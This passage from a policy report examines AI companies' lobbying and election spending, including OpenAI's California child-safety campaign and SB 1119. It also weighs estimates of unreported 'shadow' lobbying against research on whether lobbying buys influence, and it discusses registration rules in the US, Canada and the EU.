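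The LDA did not require disclosure because the campaign concerned California law. The ballot measure and the coalition's later work with legislators were both in California, although Wilkins describes the coalition as a way to appeal to federal regulators. State law applied to at least part of the campaign, since Zukas says the small print on the February flyer was legally required. It is unclear whether the law still required a notice in March, after the coalition stopped asking for support for a specific ballot measure.

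OpenAI did not reply to Gizmodo before the article came out. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, a later statement about a different political group, OpenAI wrote that groups working on AI policy should "be honest about whom they represent" and not use "tactics like astroturfing", which means passing off a sponsored campaign as a grassroots one.

In March, EPIC (2026), a privacy group, joined child-safety and technology policy organisations in urging OpenAI to withdraw the ballot measure. They argued that its protections were too narrow and that it would limit families' ability to sue. Common Sense Media and OpenAI halted the measure before it reached voters, but much of its content survived. According to *SB 1119* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a chatbot bill, the bill sought to build on the measure's framework.

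SB 1119 requires chatbot companies to determine users' ages, assess risks to children and undergo independent audits. It also lets families sue over some violations. The Senate passed it 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla.

OpenAI (2026) wrote to Newsom on August 28 in support of the bill, citing its "leadership on the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act" but not mentioning the coalition. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that Newsom signed the bill on September 10.

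### Election spending

AI companies and investors also spend money on elections, and they must disclose much of it under campaign finance law rather than the LDA. *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), by Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that favours tighter campaign finance rules, counts more than $180 million in contributions from AI developers, executives and investors ahead of the 2026 midterms.

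The money went to super PACs and "dark money" groups. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, but they must name their donors, so the public knows, for example, that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., which supports President Trump. Bloomberg Government also lists them among the biggest funders of Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports the AI industry. Dark money groups can spend on elections without naming their donors.

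Some contributors may not oppose regulation. POGO notes that some AI companies favour more oversight. The $180 million therefore measures how much people in the industry spend on elections, not how much they spend to prevent regulation.

Sources also disagree about whether some of the money came from companies or from the people who run them. The Campaign Legal Center names OpenAI as a contributor to Leading the Future, while OpenAI says any involvement with the group was personal and not on the company's behalf.

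Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* complicates this account. Nathan Leamer, who runs the affiliated group Build American AI, told the publication in May 2026 that four entities were funding his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". He may have meant Brockman's money rather than the company's. Build American AI does not have to disclose its donors, so outsiders cannot check.

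## Do the disclosed figures understate technology firms' influence on AI policy?

Several writers on AI policy argue that registered lobbying is only part of how technology firms exert influence. Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026) describes record lobbying by OpenAI and Anthropic as "only one part" of a larger effort. *Exploring the Influence of Big Tech Lobbying on Canadian Tech Policy* (Black, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that there is a widening gap between the lobbying that Canadian law covers and the other methods that large technology companies use, such as mobilising small businesses or their own users against a bill.

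The academic studies of corporate influence on AI policy discussed below do not cite Thomas and LaPira, and neither does cainhillier's post on AI lobbying reports. Applying their estimate to AI therefore seems to be an inference from their work rather than something that researchers have tested. It involves three claims, from weakest to strongest:

- Some paid advocacy on AI goes unreported.
- The unreported part is about as large as the reported part.
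- Technology firms therefore have more influence on AI law than the disclosed figures suggest.

Some paid advocacy on AI goes unreported under the LDA, such as Forbes Tate's work for TurbineOne and Rich Glick's work at PJM. But unreported work is not always secret. For example, a company's written comments on a proposed AI rule are not lobbying contacts, but agencies usually post them online under the company's name.

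### Applying the 2012 ratio to AI

Thomas and LaPira's sample contained 149 shadow lobbyists and 136 registered ones. Tanglis and O'Grady counted 3,570 registered lobbyists who reported AI work in 2025. If the same ratio held for AI, about 3,900 shadow lobbyists would be working on it (3,570 × 149/136). Leaving out people who had registered earlier but were inactive in 2012 reduces this to about 2,550 (3,570 × 97/136). Sampling error alone gives the higher figure a range of about 3,100 to 5,000.

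Neither number measures AI lobbying. The ratio covers all policy issues in a single year, when the Obama administration's limits on hiring lobbyists discouraged registration. The number of registered lobbyists has since risen from 12,389 to 13,699, which could mean there is more lobbying or that fewer people avoid registering. AI companies may also register more or less readily than other employers.

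The calculation also assumes that shadow lobbyists are as likely to work on AI as registered lobbyists, about 26% of whom reported some AI work in 2025. Even if they are, the headcount is a poor measure of the amount of AI lobbying, because most of the people counted also work on other issues. If AI took up a tenth of their time on average, the 3,570 registered AI lobbyists would do as much AI work as 357 people working on it full-time.

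Counting people also hides some unreported work, because an adviser can be registered for some clients but not others, as may be the case with Forbes Tate's work for TurbineOne. Tanglis and O'Grady note that several organisations often hire the same lobbyist, so they also count each lobbyist-client pair. Pairs would be a better unit for measuring shadow lobbying too, because they could reveal which clients an adviser is not registered for.

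The gap could be larger for AI than for other issues because federal agencies and states make so much AI policy. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) identified 40 proposed rules and requests for information on AI from ten federal agencies. Companies can influence these through written comments and talks with career staff, which the LDA mostly leaves out. It also leaves out lobbying on state AI laws, although state disclosure laws may cover that.

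But the LDA does cover some of the most important executive decisions. According to Black and colleagues, attempts to block state AI laws failed twice in Congress before President Trump pursued the same aim by executive order in December 2025. Anyone paid to press White House staff for that order was making lobbying contacts, just as if they had pressed members of Congress for a bill.

The gap could also be smaller for AI, because the leading companies are quickly expanding their registered teams. As more AI companies register, their spending totals should cover more of the lobbying by employees whom the reports do not name.

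Lobbyists may also want to be known for working on AI. Mike Hettinger, whose firm gets more than 30% of its federal lobbying revenue from AI-related work, says in Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington Among Big Firms and Upstarts* that mentioning AI gets attention in Congress. If listing AI in a report helps attract clients, the registered count may include many people who do little AI work. Multiplying that count by the 2012 ratio would then also exaggerate the number of shadow lobbyists.

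### Does more lobbying bring more influence?

Even an accurate count of shadow lobbyists would not show how much influence they have. Headcounts and spending measure effort, and research on lobbying has found only a weak link between effort and results.

The most extensive study followed 98 randomly selected federal policy issues for four years. In *Does Money Buy Power?*, an early version of the study, Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues (2007) drew on more than 300 interviews and data on over 1,200 organisations. They grouped the organisations by what they wanted on each issue, added up each side's resources and recorded whether it got its way. The richer side won between 45% and 56% of the time, depending on the measure of resources.

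That is close to a coin toss, but the test could have missed a modest advantage for the richer side. Excluding issues without a usable contest left at most 65, so the margin of error is about 12 percentage points. These results could easily have occurred even if the richer side really won 60% of the time.

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) reports that resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure in lobbying campaigns. About 60% of the campaigns failed to change policy at all.

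One of the failures was a campaign to abolish a 3% tax on phone bills. Telecommunications companies funded it, nearly 100 groups supported it and nobody organised against it. The House passed the bill in 2000 with only two votes against. The Senate delayed it, and supporters then attached it to a spending bill that the president vetoed for other reasons. By the next Congress, the budget surplus that had made the tax cut affordable was gone.

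The difficulty of changing policy helps companies that oppose new federal AI rules, since they only need to stop a law from passing, but it hurts companies that want Congress to override state laws. The same amount of lobbying can therefore have very different effects depending on what a company wants.

There is also evidence that prominent interest groups get their way. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) contrasts Baumgartner's findings with those of the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. Gilens and Page looked at the positions of 30 leading interest groups and ten industries on over 2,000 policy questions, and concluded that such groups influence policy. The two sets of findings are compatible, because a group can often get what it wants without having more resources than its opponents.

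Research on campaign contributions is relevant to AI companies' election spending, though not directly to shadow lobbying. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2002) reviewed nearly 40 papers on whether contributions changed how members of Congress voted. About three in four estimates showed either no statistically significant effect or an effect opposite to the one expected.

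They also analysed House members' votes on business issues from 1978 to 1994. With simple controls, an extra $60,000 from corporate donors moved a member's score by at most two points out of 100, compared with more than 30 points for a change of party. The effect vanished when they compared each member's votes across years. Their data predate super PACs, so the results cannot show what the AI industry's much larger current spending achieves.

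Interest groups spent about ten times as much on lobbying as on campaign contributions in 1997–98, according to Ansolabehere and colleagues. This suggests that the groups found lobbying more useful, perhaps because it gave them access to officials. But Ansolabehere and colleagues point out that access only gives a group the chance to persuade someone.

### When opponents don't know

Leech and colleagues attribute the weak link between money and success partly to competition. When one side mobilises, its opponents notice and mobilise too, so their efforts often cancel out.

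Shadow lobbying could weaken this check if opponents do not find out about it in time. Hojnacki, Berry and colleagues argue that business interests can get their way when nobody opposes them, or when their opponents cannot contest every issue. A few unreported advisers might therefore matter a great deal on a technical AI rule that hardly anyone else is following, but probably less on a prominent bill, where opponents will be lobbying anyway.

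### Access through former officials

LaPira argues that access matters even if money does not. He cites Baumgartner's study, in which only two factors predicted success: having lobbyists who had recently held senior government posts and having high-ranking allies still in government. He also cites research showing that lobbyists with government experience earn more, and that they switch issues when the member of Congress they used to work for changes committees. He reasons that lobbyists would not change subjects so easily if clients were paying only for expertise.

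This is good evidence that connections are valuable, but it has little bearing on shadow lobbyists. Baumgartner's team identified the former officials from LDA reports, so all of those officials were registered. Thomas and LaPira found that registered lobbyists were more likely than shadow lobbyists to have worked in government. If influence depends on connections, LDA reports may already cover the more influential group.

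Unregistered former congressional staff are one exception. D'Este and colleagues linked their arrival to higher revenue at large lobbying firms, but that does not show that the staff changed any policy.

### What research on AI policy has found

Studies of AI policy show how companies try to influence it, but they cannot settle the question either. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts in early 2024 about regulatory capture, which they defined as industry influence that leads to policy against the public interest. The experts included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics and people at think tanks. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

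Most of the experts did not think industry had captured US AI policy, though many were concerned about its influence. They mainly worried that companies would secure weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition.

In 15 of the 17 interviews, participants discussed companies' influence on which problems and solutions policymakers consider. Direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13, and influence through academic research in 10. Much of this influence would be missing from LDA reports even if every shadow lobbyist registered. For example, a company that funds a university lab may influence what officials later read without making any lobbying contacts.

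The interviews are now mainly of historical interest because the companies' lobbying has grown so much since then. Wei and colleagues also did not choose the experts at random, and the experts could report only what they had seen or heard about.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, searched 100 news articles for signs of corporate influence. They defined 27 patterns, including lobbying, private meetings, breaking existing laws and exaggerating what AI can do, and found 249 instances. They conclude that policymakers should treat regulatory capture as an emergency, whereas Wei and colleagues warn against declaring that it has already happened.

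The results depend heavily on which articles the researchers chose. They drew 25 from a collection they had compiled and 75 from Reuters coverage around international AI summits and negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the collection but only 3% of the Reuters articles.

The patterns were also hard to identify consistently. Two people read each article independently and chose exactly the same patterns for only 21 of the 100. They had no patterns in common for 35 articles. They settled their disagreements by discussion.

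News coverage is an especially poor way to measure shadow lobbying, because journalists can report only what they discover. A rise in reported cases could reflect better reporting, and a lack of reports could mean the lobbying stayed hidden. Birhane and colleagues say their study does not measure how much capture there is or show that the tactics it describes changed any regulation.

Tran and colleagues tested the concern that companies overwhelm regulators with technical information by analysing the sources cited in 2,664 public comments on AI. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and legal sources. The researchers found little support for the idea that comments alone let industry control what regulators know.

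Companies may still have influence through comments, since they can persuade an agency without citing much. Earlier research reviewed by Tran and colleagues found that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, disproportionately influence final rules. But a study of 854 federal rules found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

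### Shadow lobbyists on both sides

Unreported advocacy does not necessarily make the technology industry as a whole more powerful. AI companies want different and sometimes opposite policies, so one company's shadow lobbyists may work against another's. Groups that want stricter rules may have unregistered advocates too. In Leech and colleagues' study, only 61% of the citizen groups that other participants named as major players on the issue had filed a lobbying report, compared with 89% of labour unions.

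A simple calculation shows why this matters. According to figures that Wei and colleagues cite from Public Citizen, industry hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI-related issues in 2023. Suppose that whichever side uses shadow lobbyists has one for each of its own registered lobbyists:

| Who has the shadow lobbyists | Industry's share of all advocates |
|---|---|
| Both sides, in equal proportion | 85% |
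| Only industry | 92% |
| Only other groups | 74% |

Industry has a large majority in all three cases, so the disclosed figures may give a reasonable picture of the balance between industry and other groups, even if one or both sides have as many shadow lobbyists as registered ones.

### How to measure the gap

The most direct way to find out would be to repeat Thomas and LaPira's study with people who work on AI. Asking what they do for each client would help, since a job title does not show whether someone lobbies.

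Another option is to lower the registration threshold and see who appears, as Canada recently did. Companies there previously had to register in-house lobbying if it reached 32 hours a month. The Office of the Commissioner of Lobbying announced a reduction to eight hours in any four-week period (*Commissioner of Lobbying issues new interpretation bulletin lowering the registration threshold*, 2025). The change took effect on January 19, 2026 (State and Federal Communications, *Canada’s Lobbyist Threshold for Organizations and Corporations Lowered*, 2026).

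Canada counts the lobbying hours of all a company's employees together, including preparation. In an example from the Office of the Commissioner of Lobbying (2025), a company reaches the eight-hour threshold with three hours on a letter, three on an information package and a half-hour meeting that four employees attend, which counts as two hours. Time spent on other work does not affect this total, but it lowers the percentage used in the US 20% test. An executive who lobbies for 99 of 500 hours in a quarter stays below the US threshold, even though that is about 30 hours every four weeks, nearly four times the Canadian threshold.

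In Canada, outside consultants must register whenever they agree to lobby for a client, however few hours it takes. An adviser who spends 15 of 100 hours lobbying for an AI company could not avoid registering by doing more strategy work.

Comparing Canadian registrations before and after January 2026 could show how many technology companies had been lobbying below the old threshold, but it would not reveal much about what they wanted. Black and colleagues found that Canadian reports often give a company's name, the department and a broad subject, but not the company's position. LinkedIn's consultants, for example, described one topic as "online harms, protection of minors and their data online". Unlike the US, Canada also does not require companies to disclose how much they spend on lobbying.

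Records of officials' meetings could help because they do not depend on lobbyists counting their own hours. The European Union has such records, and one expert told Wei and colleagues that 77% of the registered meetings on AI held by senior members of the European Commission in 2023 were with industry. If US officials published similar records, researchers could check how many of the paid advocates those officials met were missing from LDA reports.

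National governments in Europe are less open than EU institutions. Vidal (2025) and a colleague asked seven governments for records of meetings with large technology companies about AI. Spain refused to release minutes, saying they were internal notes, and Denmark said nobody had taken any. Even a complete record of meetings would leave out phone calls and messages unless disclosure rules covered those too.

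### The case against wider registration

A lower threshold would affect many organisations besides technology companies. Philanthropic Foundations Canada's *Federal lobbying rules have changed* says that the Canadian rules now cover much more of charities' and nonprofits' work, and advises those in regular contact with federal officials to assume that they may have to register. *Surge in federal lobbying registrations projected*, by the law firm Gowling WLG, says that organisations near the old threshold will have to register or lobby much less. Meta can easily pay someone to track lobbying hours, but a small charity might stop talking to officials instead.

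Tighter registration rules also face a constitutional objection in the United States, where the First Amendment protects the right to petition the government. The paperwork and penalties could discourage people who contact officials only occasionally, even though registration does not forbid anyone from petitioning. Supporters of tighter rules can appeal to the same right. Endeavors, a University of North Carolina magazine, writes that the right "shouldn't depend on cash flow".

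Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency rules would be enough to limit industry influence. One thought publishing lobbyists' meetings would help slightly. Another cited the LDA as an example of strict enforcement, which is hard to reconcile with how rarely the government has penalised anyone under it. Publishing officials' meetings would at least put most of the record-keeping on the government, so a small charity could meet an official without counting its hours.
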